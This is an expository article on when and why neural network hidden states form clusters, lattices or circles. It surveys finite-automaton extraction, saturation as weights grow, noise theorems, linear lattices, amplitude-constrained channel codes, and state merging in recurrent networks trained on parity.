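# Discrete and lattice-like structure in the hidden states of neural networks

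## What discrete structure in continuous activations means

A neural network passes an input through layers of simple units, each of which outputs a real number called its activation. The activations at one layer or time step form a vector, the hidden state, which can in principle take any value in a continuous range. Yet after training on certain tasks, a network's hidden states sit in a few tight clusters, on a regular grid, or at even spacing around a circle. Hidden states have discrete structure when their positions are few, regularly arranged or separated from one another, beyond what a finite set of inputs would produce by itself. Researchers are interested in this structure because digital programs also move among separate states. If a network's states really are separate, someone might be able to write down a program that does what the network does.

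### Hidden states and training

In a feed-forward network each layer computes its vector from the vector of the layer before. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and applies the same function at every step:

h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t), y_t = g(h_t)

Here x_t is the symbol at step t, h_{t-1} is the hidden state from the previous step, and y_t is the output. Only the hidden state carries over between steps, so h_t must contain everything the network retains about earlier symbols.

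Transformers, the design behind current language models, have no single running memory of this kind. They compute a vector for every position in the text at every layer, and an operation called attention lets each position use information from the vectors at other positions. A claim about hidden states in a transformer therefore has to specify a layer and a position.

The functions f and g contain adjustable numbers called weights. Training usually starts from small random weights and uses a loss function to measure how far the outputs are from the right answers. Gradient descent computes a small change to each weight that would lower the loss, applies it, and repeats this many thousands of times. The ordinary loss depends only on the outputs and has no term that rewards tidy hidden states, so any tidiness that appears in them needs an explanation.

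### Finite automata and the parity machine

A finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states and a fixed rule for moving between them. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (Merrill, 2021) gives the standard definition, which consists of an alphabet Σ, a finite set of states Q, a starting state q₀, a transition function δ that maps a symbol and a state to the next state, and a set F of accepting states. The machine accepts a string if it ends in a state in F after reading the whole string.

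The recurring example in this literature is parity, the task of tracking whether the number of ones so far in a string of zeros and ones is even or odd. Two states, one for even and one for odd, are enough to solve it. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) train recurrent networks on this task in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*.

| State | Output | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
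| Even (start) | 0 | Even | Odd |
| Odd | 1 | Odd | Even |

On the string 1101, the machine goes from Even to Odd, returns to Even, stays there on the 0, and ends in Odd, which is correct because the string has three ones. It works for strings of any length. One state would not be enough, because "1" and "11" require different answers. In general, two input histories can share a state only if no continuation would require different outputs for them.

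The transition function δ and the recurrent function f both map a current state and a symbol to a new state. If a network reached one hidden vector after every history with an even number of ones, and a different vector after every history with an odd number, it would be the parity machine, with two points in a continuous space serving as the states Even and Odd.

### The forms the structure takes

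Hidden states rarely coincide exactly, so discrete structure usually appears as clusters, groups of hidden states much closer to one another than to any other group. Suppose a one-unit network produces activations of 0.11, 0.12 and 0.13 after three even histories and 0.87, 0.88 and 0.90 after three odd ones. Values within a group differ by at most 0.03, while the groups are 0.74 apart. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) examined a recurrent network that adds two binary numbers and found that some 10,000 hidden states fell into four tight clusters, one for each combination of the output bit and the carry bit. More generally, they found b bits stored as 2^b clusters, sometimes at the corners of a parallelogram or its higher-dimensional counterpart and sometimes in no evident order.

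Saturation produces clusters in a particular place, at the limits of the activation range. The sigmoid function squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and sends 0.5 to 0.62. Multiply the incoming weights by ten and the same input gives 0.993; multiply them by a hundred and the result is 1 for all practical purposes. An input of -0.5 goes to 0 in the same way. Merrill defines the saturated version of a network as the limit of this process, with all the weights θ scaled up together:

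sf(x; θ) = lim f(x; ρθ) as ρ → ∞

Tanh units have outputs between -1 and 1 and saturate at those two values, so three saturated units can produce only eight vectors. A trained network might produce (0.998, -0.995, 0.999), which is close to the saturated vector (1, -1, 1). *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) uses the fact that two fully saturated states of d units, scaled to unit length, must be identical if they are less than 2/√d apart, which is 0.2 for 100 units.

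An integer lattice is a set of points of the form h = Ak + b, where k is a vector of whole numbers, A a fixed matrix and b a fixed offset. Michaud and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 all differ by multiples of 1.5, so they equal 1.5 × {1, 2, 4, 5} + 0.2. Gaps like the one at k = 3 are typical, since training data seldom covers every point. In two dimensions the grid is usually skewed as well. If the columns of A are (2, 0) and (1, 1) and b is (0.5, 0), the pair k = (1, 2) sits at (4.5, 2). Different choices of A and b can describe the same grid, so the labels k are not unique. A discrete lattice can also be infinite. A network that keeps a running total needs a new point for every new total, and no finite automaton can track totals without limit.

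Circles suit modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around at a fixed number p, as hours do at 12. The number n sits at the angle 360° × kn/p, where the whole number k, called the frequency, is the number of full turns made in counting from 0 to p. With p = 7 and k = 1, consecutive numbers are about 51.4° apart, and adding numbers means adding their angles. For example, 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. These angles add up to 462.9°, or 102.9° after subtracting a full turn, which is the angle of 2, the value of 5 + 4 modulo 7. With k = 2, the numbers occupy the same seven positions in a different order. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) reports that weekdays and months lie on circles inside language models. But a circular arrangement does not establish how a model calculates. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026)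 reports that Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, places months on a circle but works out "six months after August" by ordinary base-10 addition.

A module is a group of units, or a subspace, that carries one variable separately from the others. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) uses a strict definition, in which each neuron encodes a single meaningful variable. If a network stores a = 3 and b = 1 as the hidden state (3, 1), changing b to 2 changes only the second unit. If the axes are rotated 45° counterclockwise, the original state becomes (2.83, −1.41), and changing b to 2 gives (3.54, −0.71), so both units change. The two variables still have separate directions in the hidden space, but each unit now depends on both.

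Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, define modules in three increasingly general ways: as separate units, as separate subspaces after a rotation, and as separate subspaces after a more general linear map. They test for modules by switching off one part of the network to see whether one task fails while another survives, then switching off a second part to see whether the reverse happens. In recurrent tanh networks trained on several cognitive tasks, their score for this double dissociation was 0.00 for groups of units, 0.37 after a rotation and 0.47 after a linear map. Modules need not be discrete, since the variable a module carries may vary smoothly. They matter here because describing a state's independent parts separately is shorter than listing all their combinations.

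### Two ambiguous words

Modular arithmetic is unrelated to modules in a network, although the words share a root. A network can add modulo 7 with every unit contributing to every part of the computation, and it can have cleanly separate modules without doing any arithmetic.

"Lattice" is even easier to misread, because papers about hidden states use it both for a regular grid of points and for a structure from order theory. In order theory, a lattice is a collection of things ordered by inclusion, in which any two have a greatest lower bound (meet) and a least upper bound (join). Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, applies this to concepts. "Bird" goes with attributes such as having feathers and laying eggs; "eagle" adds the ability to hunt and so falls under "bird". Each attribute corresponds to a direction in the model's vector space with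 a threshold along it, and a concept is the region where all its attributes pass their thresholds. Xiong and Staab (2025), in *From Tokens to Lattices*, recover similar hierarchies from models trained to fill in masked words. The regions in Xiong (2026) are continuous, and points may lie anywhere inside them, so evidence for a lattice of concepts is not evidence for a grid of points.

### Why finiteness alone is trivial

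Any network given finitely many inputs produces finitely many hidden states. For example, there are 2,047 strings of zeros and ones of length ten or less, counting the empty one. A recurrent network that reads them all visits at most 2,047 hidden states, and a table can list each state with its output and the states that follow it. Michaud and colleagues make the general point that on discrete data every network is a finite-state machine that look-up tables can describe completely. Merrill describes the same kind of object as a trie, a tree with one state for each beginning of a string. Such a tree always fits a finite sample but fails on new strings. Even with unlimited input, a computer that stores 100 activations at 32 bits each can represent at most 2^3200 hidden states, a limit set by the computer rather than by training.

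A subtler way to get a trivial result is to allow any translation between network and machine. Early philosophical accounts held that a physical system implements a computation if some mapping carries the system's states onto the computation's states. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) recount in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* how a series of "triviality arguments" persuaded many philosophers that this condition was too easy to satisfy. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a modern counterpart in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Under fairly weak assumptions, including that different inputs give different activations, a sufficiently complicated mapping aligns any network perfectly with any algorithm. They obtained perfect alignment scores even for language models with random weights, which could not do the task in question. Discrete structure therefore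 means little unless it shows up under simple measurements, such as distances or linear maps.

### What a stronger claim requires

One requirement is that the network has far fewer states than there are input histories. For parity it should have two, where the look-up table has 2,047. Van Rossem and Saxe count two hidden states as one if they are within a small threshold distance ε, so the number of states depends on ε. For the six activations above, ε = 0.05 gives two states, ε = 0.001 gives six, and ε = 1 gives one. A low count also proves little unless all members of a cluster move to the same cluster on each symbol and require the same output. Clusters can appear in untrained networks too, so the comparison with random weights is part of the evidence.

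A regular arrangement is less likely to arise by chance, but here too a loose test will find one in almost any data. The values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 lie on a grid with spacing 1.5, but they also lie on one with spacing 0.1, as does any list of numbers rounded to one decimal place. A lattice is informative when its spacing is large compared with the scatter of the data around its points. Michaud and colleagues therefore prefer the lattice that gives the shortest description of the data, counting both the size of the integer coordinates and the remaining error.

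Stability under small disturbances depends on how the network updates a hidden state, which a plot of points cannot show. Suppose each step halves any deviation from a cluster's centre and adds a new error of at most 0.01. A state that starts at the centre then stays within 0.02 of it, however long the string. If each step instead enlarges deviations by 10%, an error of 0.001 exceeds 0.1 within 50 steps. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, found that the hidden states of networks trained with a little noise returned to their original clusters after random disturbances.

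Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, ran a similar test on the weekday circle. They moved an early-layer activation of Llama-3.1-8B around the circle and measured how much later layers responded. The response was weakest at the seven weekdays and rose in the arcs between them. Activations from ordinary web text did not fill the arcs either. After subtracting the shift that each context gives to all seven days, the scatter within a weekday fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius, while neighbouring weekdays were 0.90 radii apart. This favours seven separate states over a continuous range of states. The evidence is not conclusive, because part of the sensitivity pattern came from the model's output scores for the weekday words, and because Gupta and colleagues doubt that low sensitivity always marks the states a model uses.

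### Approximate and exact descriptions

An exact description of a network gives its output on every input in a stated domain. A two-state machine that agrees with the network's output on 99.9% of steps is only an approximation. If the disagreements are independent, the machine matches the network on every step of a 1,000-symbol string only about 37% of the time.

Geiger and colleagues work with a more demanding notion, exact transformation, which covers interference with the network as well as its normal running. Let τ translate the network's states into the machine's, and ω translate interventions on the network into interventions on the machine. Then for every permitted intervention i,

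τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

where L is the network and H the machine. Running the altered network and then translating has to give the same result as translating the alteration and running the machine. In their small example two hidden units compute max(0, x₁ - x₂) and max(0, x₂ - x₁). The two are equal exactly when x₁ = x₂, so the translation replaces a pair of real numbers with one bit, "same" or "different", and the rest of the network becomes a circuit operating on such bits.

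For large networks, researchers usually test only a sample of swaps. They copy part of a hidden state from the network's run on one input into its run on another, make the corresponding swap in the proposed algorithm, and count how often the two outputs agree. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats 100% agreement as exact abstraction and anything lower as approximate abstraction to that degree. Even 100% agreement on the sample doesn't show that the untested swaps would agree.

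Michaud and colleagues used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, to prove that a program extracted from their binary-addition network adds any two binary numbers correctly. The proof doesn't cover the network itself. Whether the network gives the same answers on strings far longer than any tested depends on whether its hidden states stay close to their clusters at every step.

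## Mathematical results on when hidden states must be discrete

Whether hidden states stay close to their clusters over long strings is partly a mathematical question. Theorists have found four conditions that lead to separate states: noise in the state at every step, weights that grow without limit, a linear update with whole-number inputs, and a limited range of activation. These conditions produce different kinds of structure, and only the argument about growing weights is based on what happens during training.

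### Noise and disjoint regions

Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, proved that a recurrent network that robustly performs a finite-state computation must organise its state space to mimic the smallest automaton for that computation. Here, "robustly" means that the output is always correct even when small disturbances change the hidden state at every step. According to *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, part of an online text on discrete-time recurrent networks, the state space contains one region for each state of the automaton. These regions are closed, do not overlap, and have non-empty interiors. A point belongs to the region for a state q if the network, started from that point, gives the same outputs as the automaton started in q.

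In parity, "1" and "11" require different answers. If noise could carry the network to the same hidden state after either input, its output would be wrong for one of them. The regions of hidden states possible after "1" and after "11" therefore can't overlap. Each region has nonzero volume because the noise spreads the state over a small neighbourhood.

Casey also stated as a corollary that a noisy network of fixed size can perform only finite-state computations, but the first proof was wrong. Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, traced one error to the assumption that a closed, bounded set can contain only finitely many disjoint regions. The interval from 0 to 1 is a counterexample, because it contains the infinitely many disjoint intervals from 1/3 to 1/2, from 1/5 to 1/4, from 1/7 to 1/6 and so on. Casey (1998), in *Correction to Proof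 That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages*, acknowledged that the proof was incorrect, restated the theorem more generally and gave a new proof of the corollary.

In simple cases, a minimum region size guarantees that there are finitely many regions. Suppose one unit has outputs between -1 and 1, and noise can shift the output to any point up to 0.15 away. Each region must contain an interval of length 0.3, and the full range including noise is 2.3 long, so at most seven regions fit. With d such units the limit is (2.3/0.3)^d, or 58 regions for two units and about 3 × 10^88 for 100. Finiteness alone is therefore a weak constraint on a large network. It is even weaker if the only disturbance is a computer's rounding error, which is less than a ten-millionth for ordinary 32-bit numbers near 1.

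Disjoint regions are also a weaker property than clusters. Casey's theorem allows hidden states to spread evenly through a region. A region can even consist of several pieces, because points are grouped by the outputs that follow, regardless of distance. A parity network could have ten separate clusters for histories with an even number of ones, all within the region for Even. So the theorem does not imply state merger, in which different histories come to share one hidden state during training.

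### Building an automaton that resists noise

A one-unit parity network shows how a continuous system can keep its states apart. Let the unit follow the rule

h_t = tanh(3 s_t h_{t-1})

where s_t is +1 if the symbol is 0 and -1 if it is 1. Start at h = 1, and let Even cover all values of at least 0.5 and Odd all values of at most -0.5. From any point in Even, reading a 0 gives at least tanh(1.5), which is 0.905, and reading a 1 gives at most -0.905. Noise of up to 0.4 in either direction leaves the new value in the correct region. The same holds from Odd with the signs reversed, so the network is right on strings of any length. If the weight is 0.9 instead of 3, every step brings h closer to zero and the memory fades.

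Omlin and Giles (1996) gave a general construction of this kind in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, using weights strong enough to keep the encoded states stable. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* also reports a broader result by Šíma (1997) that any network of threshold units, which jump abruptly between two values, has a stable counterpart made of smooth units such as sigmoids. The counterpart is correct on inputs of any length. Maass and Orponen proved a corresponding result about noise. For every regular language (a set of strings that some finite automaton recognises), there is a noise level below which a recurrent network can recognise it perfectly.

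### Noise without a maximum size

Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so any hidden state can occur after any history and no network can be right every time. Maass and Orponen therefore required only that the output be right with probability at least 1/2 + ρ, for some fixed ρ above zero. They tracked the probability distribution over all possible hidden states instead of a single state. They proved that, under a mild smoothness condition on the noise, any system with a bounded state space still recognises only regular languages, even if its weights have unlimited precision. This limit is due to the noise, since Siegelmann and Sontag had shown that a noise-free recurrent network with unlimited precision and running time can simulate any computer program.

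Maass and Sontag, in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, found that Gaussian noise is far more damaging than this result suggests. They compared the distributions over hidden states that two different input histories produce. Gaussian noise gives every state some chance of landing in the same area, so each further step multiplies the difference between the two distributions by at most a fixed factor, 1 - c. After r steps the difference is at most 2(1 - c)^r. Once that is smaller than twice the required margin over 1/2, the network can no longer give the two histories different answers. On long strings, only the last r symbols can affect the decision. Such a network can recognise whether a string ends in 0 but not whether it begins with 0.

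Networks with Gaussian noise can't reliably compute parity either, because it depends on every symbol. Discrete states slow the loss of information but can't prevent it, so the failure can take a long time to appear. Suppose noise moves the hidden state of a two-cluster parity network into the wrong cluster with probability one in a million at each step. The network's answer is right 99.9% of the time after 1,000 steps, and about 57% of the time after a million.

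### Saturation as weights grow

The parity unit above settles near ±0.995, and larger weights would bring it closer to ±1. Merrill (2019), in *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*, studied the limit in which all of a network's weights grow together. In a simple recurrent network,

h_t = tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)

every unit then saturates at 1 or -1. A hidden state of d units can be only at one of the 2^d corners of a cube, however long the string, and the network is equivalent to a finite automaton. Merrill also proved the converse, that simple recurrent networks in this limit can recognise every regular language.

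The argument excludes the case in which the input to a tanh is exactly zero, since the output is then zero whatever the weights. Inputs close to zero must be scaled up a lot before the unit saturates. If a unit's input is 0.001, a hundredfold increase raises it to 0.1, and tanh(0.1) is still only 0.0997. The limit of 2^d is also high enough that a network of 100 units has about 10^30 corners, more than enough to give each history in any realistic training set its own. Saturation therefore limits where hidden states can be without forcing different histories to share one.

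Nor does it always lead to a finite set. A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, has an additional memory vector, and updates each of its cells by

c_t = f_t c_{t-1} + i_t u_t

In the saturated limit, the forget gate f_t and input gate i_t are 0 or 1, and the candidate value u_t is -1 or 1. At each step the cell keeps or erases its old value and then adds -1, 0 or 1. If it starts at zero, it holds a whole number between -n and n after n steps, so a saturated LSTM can count. The joint values of several such cells are points on an integer lattice, and the set of reachable points grows as the string gets longer.

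Merrill noted that real networks can learn strategies that depend on finite weights, so how much this limit matters depends on whether training brings networks close to it. In *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) examined 104 versions of T5-base, a language model with 220 million weights, saved at different points in training. The norm (length) of the vector of all the weights grew in proportion to the square root of the number of training steps, while the vector's direction changed less and less. They proved that if the weights approach c(t)θ′, where θ′ is a fixed vector with no zero entries and c(t) grows without limit, the network's function converges to its saturated version on every input.

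Their explanation for the square root is geometric. If each training step δ_i is at right angles to the current weight vector θ, Pythagoras's theorem gives

‖θ_t‖² ≈ ‖δ_1‖² + ‖δ_2‖² + ... + ‖δ_t‖²

If each training step is perpendicular to the weights and the steps have constant size, the norm of the weights grows as √t. In T5, the cosine between step and weights rose to about 0.15 early in training and then fell towards zero, so the two became nearly perpendicular. Late in training, the steps grew slightly, which this model of norm growth doesn't explain.

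To measure saturation, Merrill and colleagues multiplied all of a network's weights by 1,000 and computed the cosine similarity between its hidden vectors before and after. They tested four pretrained language models on 100 English sentences. Similarity in the final layer was at least 0.9 for T5 and XLNet and 0.65 for RoBERTa. Randomly initialised versions of the models scored close to zero, except for T5. Smaller transformers that they trained reached 1.00. In preliminary experiments, very strong weight decay stopped the weight norm from growing, but ordinary strengths didn't.

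These measurements are weaker evidence for discrete hidden states than they may seem. The cube argument applies only to units with a limited range, such as tanh, but transformers mostly use functions like ReLU, which outputs max(0, x) and has no upper limit. Multiplying the weights by 1,000 makes such a layer's output longer without making it discrete, and the normalisation steps in a transformer remove the extra length. A cosine near 1 means further growth in the weights would hardly change the vectors' directions, but the vectors could still point in any number of directions.

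Attention becomes discrete in the limit. A saturated attention head divides its weight equally among the positions with the highest score and gives none to the others. In the small models trained on newspaper text, most heads attended either to about one position or to about 41, the average number available. A head of the second kind averages over the text so far, so its output can take more values as the text gets longer. In a survey a few months later, Merrill still described the bias of gradient descent towards saturated networks as a hypothesis.

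### Integer lattices from linear updates

A network can also produce regularly spaced states with no saturation at all. Consider a linear recurrent network that starts at zero and receives a whole number x_t at each step:

h_t = W h_{t-1} + V x_t

The first state is V x_1, the second is W V x_1 + V x_2, and continuing in this way gives

h_t = Σ W^(t-j) V x_j, summed over j from 1 to t

Every hidden state is thus a whole-number combination of the vectors V, WV, W²V and so on. The states form a lattice if these combinations form a regular grid rather than filling the space ever more densely.

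The simplest case is a single unit with W = 1. All the powers of W are 1, so h_t = V(x_1 + ... + x_t), a running total that is a multiple of V at every step. Adding a bias b shifts the grid by b at each step. If b is not a rational multiple of the spacing V, the states from each step still form a grid, but the states from all steps together do not.

With two inputs and V = (1, √2), a single unit holds k₁ + √2 k₂, where k₁ and k₂ are the running totals of the inputs. If the inputs can be negative, these values come arbitrarily close together. For example, 17 - 12√2 is about 0.03, so the totals (17, -12) and (0, 0) give almost the same value. The form h = Ak + b describes a grid only if the columns of A are linearly independent, or at least related by rational numbers. Bicchi, Marigo and Piccoli studied the same distinction in control theory in *On the Reachability of Quantized Control Systems*,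 for machines that accept only certain fixed commands. They illustrate it with a solid that rolls over its edges on a flat plate. The centre of a cube can reach only the points of a regular grid, while for a typical pyramid the reachable points gradually fill the plane.

A network can also form a lattice by forgetting. To add the last two inputs, it must remember the previous one. Take two units with

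W = [[0, 1], [0, 0]], V = (0, 1)

where the inner brackets are the rows of W. Multiplying by W moves the second unit's value into the first and clears the second, so h_t = (x_{t-1}, x_t). Since W² = 0, no earlier input leaves a trace. The states are pairs of whole numbers, and rotating or stretching the axes turns them into a skewed grid. Michaud and colleagues found a two-dimensional lattice of this kind in a recurrent network trained on exactly this task.

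In a trained network, older inputs will rarely have exactly zero effect on the hidden state. If the two zeros on the diagonal of W become 0.001, the input from two steps earlier shifts the first unit by 0.002 times that input's value. For inputs up to 10, the shift is at most 0.02, so each grid point becomes a small cluster.

With W = 1/2 and V = 1, the spacing between possible states instead halves at each step. For inputs of 0 or 1, the possible states are 0 and 1 after one step; 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 after two; and eight values spaced 0.25 apart after three. The states at any one step are evenly spaced, but no single grid with a fixed spacing contains the states from all steps, and together they come arbitrarily close to every number between 0 and 2. After ten steps there are 1,024 states, one for each input history, spaced about 0.002 apart. Such a network stores its whole input history at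 ever finer spacing, and small disturbances erase the oldest inputs.

When there is one stream of inputs and the vectors V, WV, W²V and so on span the whole state space, the states at all steps lie on one lattice exactly when the characteristic polynomial of W, the polynomial whose roots are its eigenvalues, has whole-number coefficients. If the states lie on one lattice, W maps the smallest such lattice into itself, so W is a matrix of whole numbers in that lattice's basis and its characteristic polynomial has whole-number coefficients. Conversely, if the coefficients are whole numbers, every later vector in the sequence is a whole-number combination of the first d, where d is the dimension of the state space. This condition covers all of the cases above. The polynomial is z - 1 for W = 1 and z² for the network that forgets after two steps, while for W = 1/2 it is z - 1/2, which has a coefficient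 that is not a whole number.

This condition severely limits gradual forgetting. The product of the nonzero eigenvalues is, up to sign, one of the polynomial's whole-number coefficients, so its size is at least 1. The eigenvalues therefore cannot all be smaller than 1 in size unless they are all zero. This means a linear network whose memories all fade can have its states on a single lattice only if it erases those memories completely within a fixed number of steps. A network whose eigenvalues are all at most 1 in size can also preserve information indefinitely, as a running total does, or cycle through it, as a 90° rotation does.

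Mathematicians have studied the case where W is above 1 for its own sake. *On the topology of polynomials with bounded integer coefficients* (2011) proves that sums of powers of a number q > 1 (here, W), with whole-number coefficients between -m and m, come arbitrarily close to every real number exactly when q is less than m + 1 and is not a Pisot number. A Pisot number is a root, greater than 1, of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients and leading coefficient 1, whose other roots are all less than 1 in size. With inputs of -1, 0 and 1, m is 1, so W = 1.5, which is not a Pisot number, produces states that come arbitrarily close to every real number.

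The golden ratio, about 1.618, is a Pisot number, and *Discrete spectra and Pisot numbers* (2011) notes that for such numbers the sums stay at least a fixed distance apart. With inputs of 0 or 1, the difference between two states is a sum of powers of 1.618 with coefficients of -1, 0 or 1. Replacing 1.618 with its conjugate, -0.618, gives a number with absolute value below 1/(1 - 0.618), or about 2.62. If the states differ, the product of the two numbers is a nonzero integer, so the states are more than 0.38 apart. The states are therefore discrete, but they do not form a regular grid, because they fail the lattice test above: z - 1.618 does not have whole-number coefficients.

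The linear theory relies less on training than the other arguments do. Michaud and colleagues observe that the lattice in an affine network (one with a linear update plus a constant) is a transformed copy of the whole numbers fed into it. With inputs that vary continuously, the same weights would give continuous hidden states. We can still learn about W from a lattice, because most values of W would not preserve one. Methods for recovering A and k from a trained network use the same fact. The derivation fails once nonlinear units bend the grid, but it remains a good approximation wherever the update is nearly linear.

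### Discrete codes for a limited range

In information theory, discrete values can be the best way to send a signal of limited amplitude through noise, even when the problem involves no memory or integers. Suppose a sender transmits a number X between -A and A, and the receiver sees Y = X + Z, where Z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. The capacity of this channel is the most information that Y can carry about X, over all possible distributions of X. Smith proved in 1971 that the distribution that achieves capacity uses only finitely many values of X. If average power is limited instead of amplitude, the best distribution is Gaussian and therefore continuous.

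*The Capacity Achieving Distribution for the Amplitude Constrained Additive Gaussian Channel* (Dytso, Yagli and colleagues, 2019) restates the main condition in Smith's proof. Let i(x) be the information that the input value x contributes on average. The best distribution has i(x) equal to the capacity at every value it uses, and no greater than the capacity anywhere else in the range. This condition implies that the distribution uses only finitely many values. If it used infinitely many, they would have to accumulate somewhere, because the range is bounded. Gaussian noise makes i(x) so smooth that if it equals the capacity at an accumulating set of points, it must equal the capacity on the entire real line. The output would then have the same probability density everywhere on the line, which is impossible because the total probability would be infinite.

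Up to A ≈ 1.665, the best code has just two values, -A and A, used equally often. From there to about 2.786, it adds a third value at 0. For a tanh unit whose output ranges from -1 to 1, A corresponds to one divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Two values are best when that standard deviation is above about 0.60, and three when it is between about 0.36 and 0.60. Dytso and colleagues proved a lower bound which implies that the best code has at least 49 values when the standard deviation is 0.01.

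Researchers have not settled how fast this number grows. Dytso and colleagues conjectured that it is proportional to A. Wang (2025), in *Super-Linear Growth of the Capacity-Achieving Input Support for the Amplitude-Constrained AWGN Channel*, disproved this by showing that the number grows faster than linearly. Barletta and Dytso (2026), in *Support Size of ε-Capacity-Achieving Inputs for the Amplitude-Constrained AWGN Channel*, put the best known lower bound at order A√(log A) and the best known upper bound at order A². They also showed that about A√(log A) values are enough to get close to capacity, with a gap that shrinks at least as fast as 1/A.

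The best code has only a slight advantage when noise is low. Wang notes that the best output distribution is then almost uniform away from the edges, and that competing solutions differ by amounts close to a computer's numerical precision. This is why groups that searched for the optimum numerically reported different growth rates. A uniform, continuous spread of inputs also produces an almost uniform output away from the edges. If training favors transmitting information through a low-noise layer, a network would therefore gain very little by making its activations discrete.

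Part of the theory applies to a noisy hidden layer. If noise is large compared with a unit's range, values near opposite ends of that range are the easiest to tell apart. This is a reason to expect two-valued units when researchers inject strong noise during training. If each unit has its own range and independent noise, the best code for the whole layer combines the best codes for the separate units. Its points form a finite rectangular grid, whose spacing may be uneven.

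The result changes if the limit applies to the length of the whole vector. Dytso and colleagues describe the best code then as a finite set of concentric spheres, with points spread evenly over each sphere, so only the distance from the centre is discrete. If a layer normalises every vector to the same length and adds equal noise in all directions, then by symmetry the best code is spread uniformly over one sphere and has no clusters.

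A hidden layer also differs from a communication channel because it must compute its activations from its inputs, whereas a sender can choose any distribution of signals. Training rewards correct outputs rather than the amount of information transmitted, and correct outputs may require far less information than the channel could carry. For example, a network that computes parity needs only one bit, however many its hidden units could transmit. If the task is to estimate a smoothly varying quantity with a small average error, rounding that quantity to a few values can make the output worse. Most trained networks also run without deliberate noise.

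### Solutions that training need not find

Casey's theorem assumes a network that already performs its computation robustly, and Smith's theorem assumes the best possible code. Neither result describes how gradient descent would reach such a solution. Of the arguments above, only the norm-growth argument addresses training directly, and it assumes that all the weights keep growing in fixed proportion.

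Parity on strings of up to ten symbols shows how much freedom this leaves. A network could solve the task with the two noise-resistant states of the tanh unit above. It could also use W = 1 to count the 1s, with an output layer that maps each total from 0 to 10 to the right answer. Both networks are correct on all 2,047 strings, so a loss that depends only on those outputs can't distinguish between them. The counting network has eleven states instead of two, and a string with eleven 1s takes it to a total for which its output layer was never trained.

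## Recurrent networks trained on finite-state tasks

Van Rossem and Saxe trained a recurrent network to compute parity on all strings of up to ten symbols, to see which solution gradient descent finds. The correct automaton is known in advance, so they could compare it with what the network learned.

### From a tree of histories to a finite automaton

The network had one recurrent layer of 100 ReLU units and a linear output layer. Van Rossem and Saxe trained it from small initial weights using ordinary gradient descent on the squared error, with no weight decay or other penalty. After each pass through the training data, they extracted an automaton from the hidden states, counting two hidden states as one if the distance between them was less than 1% of the hidden states' standard deviation.

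At first the small weights kept all the hidden states close together, so the automaton had few states and arbitrary outputs. It then grew into a complete tree, with a separate state for every training string. Around the time the training loss reached zero, states began to merge, until every transition led back to an existing state and the automaton was finite. The error on long strings had hardly changed until then, but it now dropped suddenly for all lengths at once and went to zero even on strings of 10,000 symbols.

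Induction explains why a finite automaton of this kind gives the correct output for strings of any length. Suppose all the strings that share a state have the same parity, and at least one of them, w, has nine symbols or fewer. Reading a 1 from that state leads to the state that contains w followed by 1. This string is also in the training data, so its state has the right output. The same holds for a 0, and repeating the step covers strings of every length. This reasoning requires merged hidden states to be identical, but van Rossem and Saxe only required them to be close. Small differences could still grow over a long string, so the test on 10,000 symbols matters.

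### Why nearby hidden states attract

Nothing in the loss rewards merging. Van Rossem and Saxe explain it by continuity, meaning that a small change in a hidden state changes the output only slightly. Suppose two histories both require the output 0, but the network gives 0 after one and 0.3 after the other. Moving the second hidden state towards the first lowers its output, so gradient descent tends to bring the two together. Gradient descent also makes the output less sensitive to the difference between them, which reduces the error without merging. Whether the pair merges depends on which process finishes first.

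To work this out, they treated the hidden states h₁ and h₂ of two histories as vectors that training can move freely, and approximated the outputs as linear functions of the hidden state. With dh = h₂ - h₁, the squared distance at the end of training is

‖dh‖² = A_high/2 + √(A_high²/4 + A_low²)

where

A_high = ‖dh(0)‖² - (Nτ_y/τ_h) ⟨‖dy_i(0)‖² / ‖dh(0)‖²⟩

A_low = √(Nτ_y/τ_h) × √⟨‖y*_{2,i} - y*_{1,i}‖²⟩

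N is the number of continuations that follow both histories in the training data, and the angle brackets mean an average over them. For continuation i, dy_i is the difference between the network's two outputs, and y*_{1,i} and y*_{2,i} are the correct outputs. A zero in parentheses marks a value at the start of the interaction. The constants 1/τ_h and 1/τ_y are the rates at which training changes the hidden states and the output functions.

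If the two histories require the same output after every continuation, A_low is zero. The final squared distance is then A_high if A_high is positive and zero otherwise, so the pair merges when A_high < 0.

A_high is the squared distance between the hidden states minus a scaled measure of how sensitive the outputs are to that distance. In the model, these two quantities fall by equal amounts when the histories require the same outputs, so the smaller one reaches zero first. The states therefore merge if A_high is negative, but if it is positive, they stay apart and the outputs stop depending on the difference between them.

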